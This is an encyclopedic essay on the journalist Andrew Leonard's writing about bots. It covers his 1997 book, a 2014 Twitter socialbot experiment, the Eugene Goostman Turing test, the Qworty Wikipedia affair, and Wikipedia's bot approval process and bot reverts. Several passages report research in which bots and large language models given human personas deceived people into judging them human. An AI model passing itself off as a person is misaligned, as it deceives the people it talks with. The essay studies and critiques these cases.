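# Andrew Leonard's later writing on bots: Twitter, Wikipedia and political manipulation

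## Who Andrew Leonard is and what he meant by a bot

Andrew Leonard, born in 1962, is an American journalist who has written about the internet since 1994. His book *Bots: The Origin of New Species*, published in September 1997, is an early popular history of bots, which are programs that act online with little or no human input while they run. Most of the bots in the book ran in text-only chat rooms, games and discussion groups. Over the next twenty years, people also began to use the word for hijacked home computers, automated Twitter accounts and even paid commenters typing by hand. Leonard spent most of those years at the online magazine Salon, where he worked until 2014 and wrote again about automated accounts and online manipulation in a few columns.

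Salon's author page describes Leonard as a technology reporter, editor, blogger and staff writer who spent fifteen years at the magazine, and before that freelanced for Newsweek, Rolling Stone and Wired. *Bots the Origin of New Species* (1996), a short Publishers Weekly notice, traces his book on bots to an article he wrote for Wired. That article was "Bots Are Hot!" (1996), and Wired's imprint HardWired published the book. In the month the book appeared, Salon also ran his "Spam Bombers", a look inside a junk-mail operation. Rosenberg (2002), in *Spam-a-rama*, recalled that Leonard's editor assigned him the piece. Leonard (2013), in *My Wikipedia hall of mirrors*, mentions later work, including six years of "How the World Works", his Salon blog on globalization and economics, and a history of free software that he never finished.

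### A robot made of software

Andrew Leonard's book *Bots*, as quoted on its LibraryThing page, defines a bot as "a software version of a mechanical robot." Leonard adds that everyone from teenagers in chat rooms to leading computer scientists writes bots, and that they hold conversations, stand in for people or carry out specific tasks. He doesn't say in that passage how long the program must run, how much it must decide for itself, or whether it must deal with people. In *Review:Bots*, published on the technology site Slashdot in April 1999, Stern defined a bot more precisely as a long-lived software process that runs with little or no human input and has some capacity to make decisions.

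Leonard's candidate for the first bot is a program from 1963, which he calls the "ur-bot", the ancestor of all the others, though he admits that many programmers would scoff. Writer Response Theory's *Bots, Demons & Dolls* (2005), an essay that follows the book's early chapters, retells the story. Fernando Corbató and his team were running a time-sharing system, in which many people use one computer at once, on an IBM 7094. They wanted some jobs to run without constant supervision, so they wrote a program that repeatedly scanned the machine's files for any that had changed since its last pass. Corbató wanted to name it after the demon that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined sorting molecules between two rooms, so that one grew hot and the other cold without using energy. A colleague, Michael Bailey, proposed the older spelling, "daemon", after the spirit that Socrates said accompanied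 him.

The spelling "daemon" mattered to Leonard because Socrates thought of his daemon as neither good nor evil, yet at his trial it came to be seen as sinister. Leonard concludes that a go-between with another world "doesn't have to be beneficent" and need not be wicked either, an idea that underlies the rest of the book. It can change from one to the other with the context or the mood of the crowd. Applied to software, this means that nobody can tell a good bot from a bad one by reading its code without also knowing who is running it, where, and on whom.

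### The biology

The book's other large idea, which appears in its subtitle, is that bots are a kind of species. The publisher's copy, as it appears on QBD's *Bots* page, calls them "cyberspace's first indigenous species", and Leonard develops the comparison at length. He gives bots habitats (chat networks, discussion groups, virtual worlds and the web) and ancestors, including the conversation program Eliza, which he calls "Bot erectus". His version is less tidy than the slogan suggests, since he describes the bot family tree as "a warped and twisted structure", no more like Darwin's tree than a blackberry bush is like a weeping willow.

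The evolutionary metaphor is partly accurate, since some bots do descend from others. Kenneth Schweller wrote a talking bot called MrChat for College Town, a virtual world he had built, and Writer Response Theory notes that many other bot writers then adopted his code. Copying with changes is at least half of what Darwin's theory requires. The other half is selection, which programmers carry out when they see a bot fail, rewrite it and release it again. Stern thought natural selection "clearly does not apply", but one Slashdot reader replied by asking why a programmer's judgement should not count as a natural force. Kirkus Reviews (1997) accepted Leonard's Darwinian point that species improve only through conflict, but thought his subtitle went a bit far in hinting that bots might be a form of artificial intelligence. The metaphor is probably safest as a description of an arms race between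 programmers. A more literal reading obscures the programmers, whom one would want to find when something goes wrong.

### Talkers, Barneys and cancelbots

Leonard's plainest example of a bot is Eliza, a chatbot (a bot that converses in ordinary language) that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It played a psychotherapist, answering each remark the user typed with a reply from a stock of prepared phrases. Leonard credits it as the first software to impersonate a human being successfully. Kenneth Colby followed in 1972 with Parry, which played a paranoid patient. Michael Mauldin later released Julia into TinyMUD, a text-only game world that James Aspnes had created in 1989. Julia chatted with players and performed services for them, and Leonard reports that it "inspired countless hackers" to build bots of their own.

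Talking bots could not keep up the illusion of being human for long. People usually judged them by the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written conversation from a person's, and Leonard named a chapter "One Big Turing Test". From 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could fool human judges. Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters*, written around the 1996 contest, reported that no program had done so consistently, although judges had mistaken a few of the humans for computers.

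The book's opening chapter, "A Plague of Barneys", is set in Point MOOt, one of the text-based worlds known as MOOs, where users could write programs that ran inside the world itself. In 1993 a swarm of bots modelled on Barney, the purple dinosaur of children's television, overran Point MOOt while singing his "I love you" song. Stern blames sloppy programming. The bots did harm without needing to fool anyone, because there were so many of them and each kept running whether or not its author was paying attention.

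Kirkus Reviews considered Usenet, the internet's old system of public discussion groups, the source of Leonard's best example of the daemon's good and bad sides. The newsgroup soc.culture.russian had filled up with abuse and off-topic posts until a moderating bot began filtering them. Elsewhere on Usenet, in 1996, a bot cancelled many messages concerning minorities, most prominently Jews and Asians.

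The tool behind that second episode began as a response to spam, as How We Get To Next's *Talking With Bots* recounts independently of Leonard. In 1994 a law firm had a program post its advertisement for green-card paperwork to about 6,000 newsgroups. Because the program posted each copy separately, readers' software could not filter out the duplicates, and people paying high prices for access saw the same advertisement in group after group. Arnt Gulbrandsen responded with the idea of a "cancelbot", which would compare messages with a list of known spam and remove the matches. Such a program can also censor other messages if it is given a different list. Unlike the Barneys, which malfunctioned, the 1996 program appears to have done exactly what its operator wanted, so Kirkus Reviews seems wrong to call the cancellations technology gone "horribly awry".

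### What reviewers made of it

Publishers Weekly liked the book and credited Leonard with turning scattered online folklore into history without forgetting that he was writing about code. Kirkus Reviews found it intriguing and somewhat frightening.

Stern gave the book five out of ten. The main complaint was that its definition of a bot was so wide that it included both the programs that regulars used to manage chat channels and the dancing paperclip in Microsoft Word. Because most background software is dull, Leonard then had to ignore nearly everything the definition covered and write about the few kinds that were visible and seemed to have personalities. Stern also thought the history was too short to support lessons, and found the ones Leonard offered banal: badly tested bots can get stuck in endless conversations with each other, and when someone writes a harmful bot, someone else writes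 a bot to fight it and both sides keep reprogramming. But Stern said the research "can not be faulted", since Leonard had tracked down the people who wrote much of the software he described. Stern particularly admired the pages on how the artificial intelligence boom of the 1980s collapsed because it had promised too much, and wished the whole book had been about that.

Leonard replied in the comments and largely conceded. He wrote that Stern's remarks on the meaning of "botness" were "well taken" and that the question had been the hardest thing to work out in the book. The most difficult case was the Wumpus, the monster in the 1970s computer game Hunt the Wumpus, which moved at random from cave to cave each time the player moved. Leonard had classed it as a bot. He recalled asking the editor of the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, whether that was defensible, and getting a furious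 reply from Eric Raymond, later a well-known advocate of open-source software. Another commenter, who had written bots for a living, agreed with Leonard that the Wumpus was a bot, because a bot is any software that its designer wants to behave like an independent being, however simple the behaviour. Stern also softened, writing that the review had overcorrected after complaints about being too kind to an earlier book, and that everybody should buy this one.

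### The word moves on

Two decades later, the breadth of Leonard's category had become a problem for researchers. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) call his book a pioneering early work and an excellent example of how unclear the term already was. They say his "bot kingdom" lumps together web crawlers, indexing programs, chatbots and the simple agents in early online games, each of which now has its own community of researchers.

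Their typology includes crawlers and chatbots, which were already called bots in the 1990s, as well as later meanings of the word. In the 2000s, computer security specialists began to use "bot" for a computer that malicious software has taken over, and "botnet" for a group of such computers under one operator's automated control. The operator can have them all send spam or flood a website with requests until it fails. The largest spam botnets had hundreds of thousands of machines and sent billions of emails a day. One of them grew from a worm called Storm. According to Scientific American's *Spam*, an excerpt from a history of the subject, Storm distributed junk mail and hijacked more computers to do the same.

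Salon's *Invasion of the spambots* (2004) still uses "bot" in the older sense of a program. Its bots planted links in blog comments, chat rooms, wikis and the visitor logs of websites, chiefly because Google ranked a page partly by the number of links pointing to it. Site owners responded with the CAPTCHA, a distorted word meant to be readable by people but not by software. Within a year of the first working prototype, programmers were claiming to have cracked Yahoo's version, and pornography sites got around the test by having their visitors solve the puzzles for the bots. This is close to the contest of bot and counter-bot that Stern had found banal, except that one side also used humans. By November 2006 Wired was running a general warning about "Attack of the Bots", and Adweek's *NYT Writes Wired Article, Two Years Later* teased the New York Times for reporting on the same networks of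 "zombie" computers almost two years afterwards.

Twitter, founded in 2006, let outside developers control accounts through software, and "bot" came to mean the account as well as the program. Gorwa and Guilbeault distinguish "socialbot" from "social bot". "Socialbot" comes from security research and means an automated account with an invented identity that passes for a person. "Social bot" is a looser term that social scientists use for programs that produce content and interact with people on social media. The distinction is fussy, but confusing different kinds of bots can mislead readers. Writers on social media often cite estimates that bots make up more than half of all web traffic, but those bots are mostly crawlers and similar programs that don't interact with people.

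### Three awkward cases

Gorwa and Guilbeault recommend asking how a system works, what it can do, and what people use it for, rather than offering a single definition to replace Leonard's. Those questions help with cases where his definition is unclear.

A script that posts the weather forecast every morning at six is a bot because it acts online and runs without human intervention, even though it decides almost nothing. On Leonard's view, it is a direct descendant of Corbató's daemon. A person who writes a week of posts on Sunday and schedules them is harder to classify, because the software controls only the timing. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether such a user is a "cyborg", which other researchers had defined as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". They leave the question open because nobody has settled how much automation makes someone a cyborg.

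A hijacked computer in a botnet is called a bot in computer security, but it is not one in Leonard's sense. The malicious program on it might qualify as a software robot, but the computer itself, which its owner may still be using, does not. Gorwa and Guilbeault likewise distinguish these commandeered machines from automated agents such as chatbots.

A person who pastes slogans from a template into fifty threads is not a bot, even if the posts look mechanical. If that person hides behind a false identity, the account is a sock puppet, a term Gorwa and Guilbeault want to keep for accounts under manual control. With enough sock puppets, a small team can practise astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support, without writing any code. Journalists and even researchers regularly call manually run accounts bots; in one 2017 experiment, the "bots" were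 accounts that the experimenter ran by hand. This distinction is also the most important one in practice, because a bot detector, software that estimates from an account's behaviour how likely it is to be automated, can miss an account that a human helps run.

### The later pieces

Leonard's later writing covers both human editors and bots. *Revenge, Ego and the Corruption of Wikipedia* (Leonard, May 2013) exposed a novelist who had spent years settling scores on the encyclopedia under a pseudonym, and "My Wikipedia hall of mirrors" followed on 31 May. Both are about human editors. His column on bots proper, *Robots aren't getting smarter — we're getting dumber* (Salon, 9 June 2014), is about automated Twitter accounts that pass for people. These are occasional columns, not a sustained investigation of bots. Salon's listings of his work from the period include them alongside pieces on the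 stock-market launch of the company behind Candy Crush, the missing airliner MH370 and how to stop the next Edward Snowden.

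## Twitter bots that pass for people

In his Salon column of 9 June 2014, Leonard connected two news stories about bots. The weekend before, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had supposedly passed the Turing test at the Royal Society in London. Leonard thought the claim bogus and the program feeble, but it had still fooled some of the judges. In the other story, researchers had released automated accounts on Twitter and collected thousands of follows, including for bots that strung words together by a crude statistical method. The researchers suggested that people write tweets so informally and ungrammatically that simple programs can match them. Leonard emphasised that sentence and concluded from it that Twitter's users had sunk to the machines' level by creating "an environment in which stupid robots can rule."

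This is partly a joke, and the subtitle refers to the "irreversible decline" of human intelligence. The serious claim is that the medium explains the deception better than any intelligence in the machine does. That claim holds only if the bots really deceived people and careless writing was the reason.

### Eugene Goostman

The University of Reading organised the test. Its press release, quoted in Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test*, announced that Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute typed conversations. A Techdirt commenter who said he had been a judge wrote that there were 30 trials per chatbot, though Leonard's phrase "one out of three judges" could suggest a panel of three. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, by the organisers, Warwick and Shah (2015), mentions ten conversations that earned the pass.

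Each judge typed to a program and a hidden human at the same time for five minutes, or about two and a half minutes each. The judge could mark either one as human, machine or unsure. Under Warwick and Shah's scoring, "unsure" about the machine counts in the machine's favour. At the same event, a technical fault stopped another program, Cleverbot, from sending anything, and its judge marked it unsure. Warwick and Shah accept that a machine could therefore, in theory, pass the test by staying silent.

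Goostman mostly changed the subject. When one judge asked how heavy it was, it replied that its grandfather had taught it not to give out information about itself, and asked where the judge was from. That judge, an expert on robotics, marked both partners as human despite knowing that one was a machine. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson got further by insisting on simple questions. When he asked an online version of the program how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Vladimir Veselov, one of Goostman's creators, also played down the result, saying that the contest's conditions had made the task simpler and that there was "no scientific breakthrough".

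Critics also objected to the test's setup. Techdirt complained that the boy's age and nationality excused his mistakes in advance. It also objected that the organisers had declared victory after one event with judges they had picked, and that Cleverbot had reportedly convinced 59% of judges three years earlier. The commenter who had served as a judge defended parts of the event, saying that judges could ask anything they liked. But he thought five minutes was too short for two conversations, especially with delays built into the program's replies, and said some judges were confused about the rules.

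Commentators also disagreed about what Turing had asked for. In 1950 he wrote that he believed an average interrogator would, in about fifty years, have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Warwick and Shah treat this as the pass mark because Turing gave no other numbers. Aaronson calls it a prediction and points out that the sample conversation in Turing's paper is far beyond anything Goostman could manage. Aaronson's reading fits the wording better. However, Leonard went too far when he wrote that Turing "set no bogus five-minute time restrictions", because the five minutes do come from Turing, though only as part of a forecast.

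### The 120 bots

Leonard took his figures for the Twitter experiment from a report in Technology Review and got some details wrong. He wrote that "Argentinian" computer scientists had created "hundreds" of bots, though his next paragraph gives the correct number, 120. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment. Three of its four authors worked in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and the fourth in Shibpur, India.

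The team built its socialbots with Realboy, an open-source project for making believable Twitter accounts. Each bot had a name, a biography, a picture and ten starter tweets. At random intervals, it either posted a new tweet or retweeted one from an account it followed. It then followed one to five people from a list of targets, along with some of the users who had followed it. All the bots were inactive between 22:00 and 09:00 Pacific time, as if asleep. The team took 20 days to create the accounts and later monitored them for 30 days.

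Freitas and colleagues varied four things:

- **Gender:** half the profiles were male and half female.
- **Activity:** half the bots woke at intervals of up to an hour, and half at intervals of up to two hours.
- **Writing:** half posted only tweets copied from strangers, chosen because they contained words the targets often used. The rest also used a Markov generator, which counts which words follow which in a sample of real tweets and then picks each new word according to those counts.
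- **Targets:** each bot pursued one of three lists of 200 people. One list was random, one consisted of people who tweeted about JavaScript programming, and one consisted of software developers with close ties to each other.

The generator could produce passable text, such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see", but it often broke off mid-sentence.

Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots during the month, leaving 82, or about 68%. Together, the 120 bots received 4,999 follows from 1,952 users, an average of about 42 per bot and 2.6 per following user. The second average is unsurprising, since 40 bots pursued each list of 200 people. The follows were unevenly spread, and more than a fifth of the bots finished with over 100 followers.

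High activity was the most effective way for the bots to gain followers. Activity level explained between 49% and 73% of the variation in follower numbers, depending on the target list. Bots that pursued the JavaScript programmers gained the most followers, and those that pursued the close-knit developers gained the fewest. Gender made no difference overall, although the close-knit developers were more likely to follow female profiles. The way the bots wrote their tweets explained about 12% of the variation among random users and less than 3% on each of the other lists.

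Leonard was most struck by the bots that wrote some of their own tweets. They gained slightly more followers than the bots that only copied, and many more replies, mentions, retweets and favourites. Freitas and colleagues concluded that Twitter users could not tell generated tweets from human ones.

That comparison is weak because it leaves out the suspended bots. Most of those were among the last thirty or so that the team created, and nearly all of that batch were low-activity bots that used the generator. The generator bots that survived were therefore mostly high-activity ones, which may be why they did better. Only about a quarter of their posts were generated text, since half were retweets and half of the rest were copied. The three bots with the highest scores on Klout, a measure of online influence, did not use the generator.

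### Does a follow mean that someone was fooled?

Leonard's argument works only if following a bot shows that someone took it for a person. Freitas and colleagues did not ask the followers what they believed, and people can knowingly follow a bot. In a later experiment, reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants tended to follow a bot that gave accurate information, although 51% of those in the group with the bot reported having interacted with one, compared with 22% in the control group.

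Many of the followers may not have been people either. The team had checked by hand that humans ran the accounts on its target lists, but those lists held at most 600 users, so at least 1,352 of the 1,952 followers, more than two thirds, came from outside them. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2011 experiment in which a team at Texas A&M University set up Twitter accounts that posted only gibberish. The accounts still attracted many followers, and these turned out to be bots that followed strangers at random to build up their own circles.

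Automatic follow-backs could also explain some of the total. The bots in the Freitas study followed other users first, and some of those users may have followed back out of habit or through software that returned every follow. On Facebook, according to Ferrara and colleagues, more than 20% of real users accepted friend requests indiscriminately, and more than 60% accepted them from anyone who shared a contact with them. The published totals do not separate deliberate follows from automatic ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

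The bots also followed each other at the start, so that their profiles would not look empty. Freitas and colleagues presumably left these follows out of their total of 4,999. If each bot followed the other 39 in its group, the bots made 4,680 follows among themselves. Including all of them would leave only 319 follows from the more than 1,800 other users who followed the bots.

Replies and mentions are better evidence than follows because they take more effort. The bots received 2,128 interactions from 1,187 users, but that figure also includes retweets and favourites. A person who favourites a copied tweet is approving of something a human wrote.

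A clearer case of deception comes from the same week. Leonard had asked how hard it could be for a bot to imitate "doge-speak", the mock-broken English of a popular dog meme. *How online 'chatbots' are already tricking you*, an article by Chris Baraniuk, describes a bot called wise_shibe on the Reddit forum for dogecoin, a digital currency named after the same meme. The bot posted remarks in the style of ancient proverbs, and readers liked them enough to send it small tips. Some became suspicious when it stayed active at all hours and began repeating itself. When members found out, some were furious and others didn't mind. One regular was amused but felt cheated. Her reaction shows that she had taken the bot for a person, which can't be inferred from a follower count.

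None of this is evidence that people are getting dumber. The Twitter study covers a single month, does not measure intelligence and has no earlier group for comparison. In his own book, Leonard credits Eliza with successfully impersonating a human in the 1960s, long before Twitter existed, which undercuts the idea.

### Tests with large language models

Later experiments support Leonard's point about tweets better than the 2014 study did. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 people to judge whether tweets came from a human or from GPT-4o, a large language model (a system that learns to write fluent prose from large amounts of text). The participants were right 61.2% of the time. After the team trained the model further on 2,000 real tweets, accuracy fell to 53.9%, little better than guessing. The standard model wrote longer tweets than people do and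 used too many emojis, and the extra training largely removed both differences.

Twitter also seems easier to imitate than some other sites. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine models write replies for Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained software to pick out the artificial ones (*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, 2025). The software made more mistakes on Twitter than on the other two, but it still identified artificial replies well above chance. A reply that gets past a human reader may therefore still contain statistical signs that a machine wrote it.

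The biggest change since 2014 is that machines can now pass for people in conversation, where a judge can ask follow-up questions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used the same basic setup as the Goostman event, in which a judge types to a human and a machine for five minutes. Judges had to choose which was human, with no "unsure" option, so a machine they could not tell from a person would win about half the time. In the experiment, 126 students and 158 online workers played 1,023 games. A second experiment, with 205 online workers, gave judges 15 minutes per game and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

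| Program | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| Eliza | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The "persona" was an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The models did much worse without it, and a sceptic could compare it to Goostman's pose as a Ukrainian boy. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine in this format has to seem more human than the real person beside it, which simple tricks alone cannot achieve. This is fair, but it leaves open how far the results depend on one well-chosen prompt.

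Another objection is that 73% is too high. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which criticises an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, argues that a machine should never "outperform" humans at being human, and that its best possible score is 50%. On that view, judges could tell GPT-4.5 and a person apart but mistook the machine for the human, so the objection does little to ease worries about deception.

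These results make the part of Leonard's argument that rests on Goostman's weakness out of date. In 2014 he could write that AIs "may or may not be getting smarter" and explain a successful deception by the low standards of the setting. That explanation no longer works when a model passes after 15 minutes of questioning. The judges were not helplessly gullible either, since they correctly identified the human in 77% of the short games against Eliza and 83% of the long ones.

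Machines have not passed every recent test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), the older GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-player Turing test with no time limit. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four and found that people only sometimes mistook the models for humans. Speech is harder to fake than text, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026) human judges listening to spoken dialogues correctly classified 84% of those between a person and a machine.

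Judges in Finland, however, did poorly even with extra time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, which has less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and spoken forms. They let the model write its own instructions for passing as human and set no time limit, so games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The sample is small, but the judges' reasons bear directly on Leonard's complaint about sloppy language. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. One chose the human partly because of a missing comma and a word like "gonna".

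## Wikipedia's human manipulators and its automated editors

In May 2013, Leonard exposed a novelist who had been editing Wikipedia for six years under the pseudonym "Qworty". By his own count, the novelist had made 13,000 edits, including some to the pages of writers he had quarrelled with. He typed them himself, so this was manipulation by a person rather than a bot.

### The Qworty affair

Leonard first noticed Qworty in late April 2013. The writer Amanda Filipacchi had published an article in the New York Times about sexist editing on Wikipedia, and Qworty responded by editing pages associated with her. Wikipedia editors call such changes "revenge edits". Some editors still defended Qworty because he was known for removing self-promotion.

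The clearest examples come from the page on the late Southern writer Barry Hannah. In the early hours of 27 January 2013, Qworty made 14 edits to it. He removed quotations from Hannah's work, a list of his prizes and 20 links to interviews, obituaries and reminiscences. He also deleted a phrase calling Hannah a good mentor and changed the cause of death from "natural causes" to "alcoholism". Leonard pointed out that the obituaries gave a heart attack as the cause and said Hannah had been sober for years. Another editor later removed the alcoholism claim.

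Two weeks after Leonard's first article, researchers from Wikipediocracy, a website critical of Wikipedia, told him they believed Qworty was the novelist Robert Clark Young. Their evidence came from Wikipedia's public edit histories. In March 2007, about five minutes after opening the account, Qworty archived the talk page (where editors discuss an article) for Young's entry, so readers needed an extra click to see a discussion of whether Young was editing the entry himself. Two other accounts, each used only once, then deleted the most awkward passages from the archive. Qworty had also edited the pages of several writers connected with the Sewanee Writers' Conference in Tennessee. Young had attended a workshop there in 2001, co-taught by Hannah, and had attacked the conference in print in 2005.

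All of this evidence was circumstantial. When Leonard contacted Young on 14 May, Young denied ever having a Wikipedia account. Two days later he sent a confused reply that mentioned Leonard's "extensive blocking history" on the site. Leonard had never had an account there, but the remark showed that Young knew more about how Wikipedia disciplines its users than he had claimed. That afternoon Qworty settled the identification by posting a statement admitting that he was "Bob Young". He said that his edits complied with Wikipedia's policies and that he had first joined because writers he was feuding with had vandalised the entry about him.

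In Salon's *Wikipedia's anti-Pagan crusade* (2013), Leonard added that Qworty had spent much of 2012 trying to get pages on Pagan and New Age figures deleted. The writer David Jay Brown lost his page that November, after Qworty accused him of being almost the only source for it. Young himself had created a page about one of his own essays, listing the journals that he said had offered to publish it. Brown admitted to breaking the self-promotion rules when he first edited Wikipedia. After the exposure, he took revenge by nominating Young's page for deletion on the same grounds. He did not expect to succeed, because Leonard's articles had made the affair notable.

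### How Wikipedia responded

Moments before Leonard's main article appeared, a member of Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which rules on serious disputes, ordered Qworty to stop editing biographies of living people other than himself. The order would still have let him edit Hannah's page, because Hannah was dead. After publication, Wikipedia blocked Qworty indefinitely for harassment, lying and breaking its rules on biographies, as Leonard reported in Salon's *Wikipedia cleans up its mess* (2013), and editors began investigating his sock puppets. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote that he would have banned Qworty years earlier and that the failure to do so pointed to "serious deficiencies in our systems". Wales had warned Qworty about incivility in 2010.

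Even this response depended on Qworty's confession. Wikipedia forbids editors from revealing each other's real identities, and one commenter noted that if Qworty had not named himself, an editor could have been blocked just for linking to Leonard's article.

Digitopoly's *Revenge Editing and Wikipedia*, a blog post prompted by the series, argued that no simple tweak would solve the problem, because few people watch obscure pages and every editor has a good deal of discretion. A reader replied that Leonard should have reported how long the bad edits stayed up and how many people saw them. The criticism is fair, because the edit history and viewing figures for Hannah's page were public, and the reader linked to them, but Leonard wrote only that someone removed the alcoholism claim "later", without saying how much later. A second commenter partly answered this by explaining that editors had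 started a clean-up project and were only then reversing changes that Qworty had made years before. It is still unknown how many readers those changes misled.

By the end of May, the affair had led to a Wikipedia page about Leonard. "My Wikipedia hall of mirrors" describes how he watched strangers write it. They classed him among "Critics of Wikipedia" and gave a tenth of his biography to his skill at cooking scallion pancakes. The conflict-of-interest rules barred him from correcting the page, and he wrote that he now understood why so many writers break them. Instead he complained in Salon about what the page had left out, and Wikipedia's editors added some of the information. The column is mostly a joke, but it reveals a real gap in the rules, since a journalist who can't edit his own page can get much the same result through a column, without using sock puppet accounts.

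### Sock puppets, undisclosed bots and approved bots

Young's extra accounts were sock puppets, which hid who was writing. The operator of an undisclosed bot hides the automation by presenting the bot's account as a person's. An approved bot edits from its own labelled account, has a known operator, and does a job that other editors have agreed to. A check for automation would have cleared Qworty because the account wasn't automated.

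Approved bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, describe how the English edition controls them. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of programmers and other editors, must approve a bot for a specific task before it may edit articles. The operator must respond to concerns from anyone, both before and after approval, or the group can withdraw permission. Any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or does something outside its approved task. Operators must also program their bots to leave a short summary of each edit.

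One of these bots, ClueBot NG, undoes vandalism without waiting for a human to look at it. Its operators' public documentation describes roughly these steps:

1. The bot retrieves each new edit and compares the page before and after.
2. It converts the change into numbers, such as how much text the editor removed and how many words are in capitals. A separate calculation estimates how typical the added words are of vandalism.
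3. A neural network, trained on edits that people had labelled as vandalism or not, combines these numbers into a single score between 0 and 1.
4. The bot compares the score with a threshold. The operators set this by deciding what share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake.
5. If the score is high enough, the bot runs some final checks. It spares editors who have a long record and few warnings, and it normally avoids reverting the same person on the same page twice in a day.
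6. If the edit fails these checks too, the bot restores the earlier version and warns the editor. In serious cases it also reports the editor to the administrators.

ClueBot NG was already running when Qworty edited Hannah's page, but it was very unlikely to catch him. Replacing "natural causes" with "alcoholism" leaves a well-formed sentence that looks just like a genuine correction. The program would have had to check the obituaries to find that the change was false. Removing 20 links might have raised the edit's score, though editors often cut surplus links. Qworty had also made 13,000 edits, so he would probably have been exempt as an established user. That exemption leaves newcomers most exposed to the bot's mistakes, and Geiger and Halfaker cite earlier research on the harm done when an anti-vandalism bot reverts someone's first contribution.

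### Do the bots fight each other?

In Leonard's book, programmers write bots to defeat other people's bots. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues cite the book in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), where they asked whether conflict also arises among Wikipedia's bots, which are all supposed to be helping. The journal PLoS ONE published their study in 2017.

They examined edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. They measured disagreement by counting reverts, which are edits that undo an earlier edit by restoring the previous version of the page. For each pair of bots they kept a running score, adding one when the first bot reverted the second and subtracting one when the second reverted the first. A steadily climbing score meant that only the first bot was reverting the other, while a score that fluctuated around zero meant that the two were taking turns.

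On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots about 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. The bot average was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. Among English pairs with at least one revert, both editors reverted each other in 46% of the bot pairs and 9% of the human pairs. The typical gap between two bots' reverts was a month, and some exchanges lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to cooperate "may end up in continuous disagreement".

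The contrast between 105 and 3 is misleading by itself, because bots make far more edits than people do. By the study's figures, about 2 in every 1,000 bot edits on English Wikipedia reverted another bot, while 79 in every 1,000 human edits reverted another human. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that the higher totals do not mean bots fight more.

Geiger and Halfaker's more basic objection was that a revert between bots is usually not a disagreement. Their main example is a bot called Addbot. Each Wikipedia article used to contain a hidden list of links to the same article in other languages, and dozens of bots kept these lists up to date. Then Wikidata, a central database, made the lists redundant. On 14 February 2013 Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland, asked permission for Addbot to delete the links from each article after checking that Wikidata already held them.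 The Bot Approvals Group agreed within two days, and Shoreland also obtained approval from other language editions.

Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits that other bots had made to English Wikipedia, or about one every twelve seconds. This was a planned clean-up that was completed without major objections, but a measure that counts every revert as conflict would make it the largest bot fight on record. The clean-up came too late to be in Tsvetkova and colleagues' data, so it doesn't affect their figures, but it does show a weakness in their measure.

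To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven languages, up to the end of 2016. Half of them undid an edit that was more than two months old. In 93% of the cases on English Wikipedia, the other bot did not revert back on the same article. Tsvetkova and colleagues had earlier found that 46% of pairs reverted each other, but they counted a pair as reciprocal if each bot had reverted the other anywhere on the site. Two bots that do the same chore on thousands of pages will eventually meet that condition. For example, when an editor renames an article, one bot updates the old titles that forward readers to it. If another editor restores the name months later, a second bot changes them back, even though only the two editors disagreed.

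Geiger and Halfaker then sorted the reverts by their edit summaries, checking samples by hand. About 96% were repairs to forwarding pages and language links. The researchers estimated that genuine conflict made up no more than 4% of the total, and probably about 0.5%. The lower figure rests on more assumptions, since it excludes any revert that came after 180 days or was the only one between those two bots on the page. Edit summaries can also be wrong. In July 2016, a bug in CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, made it delete parts of references while labelling the edits as "rescuing" them. Another bot, AnomieBOT, kept repairing the damage. The two bots reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times on one article in four days, before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

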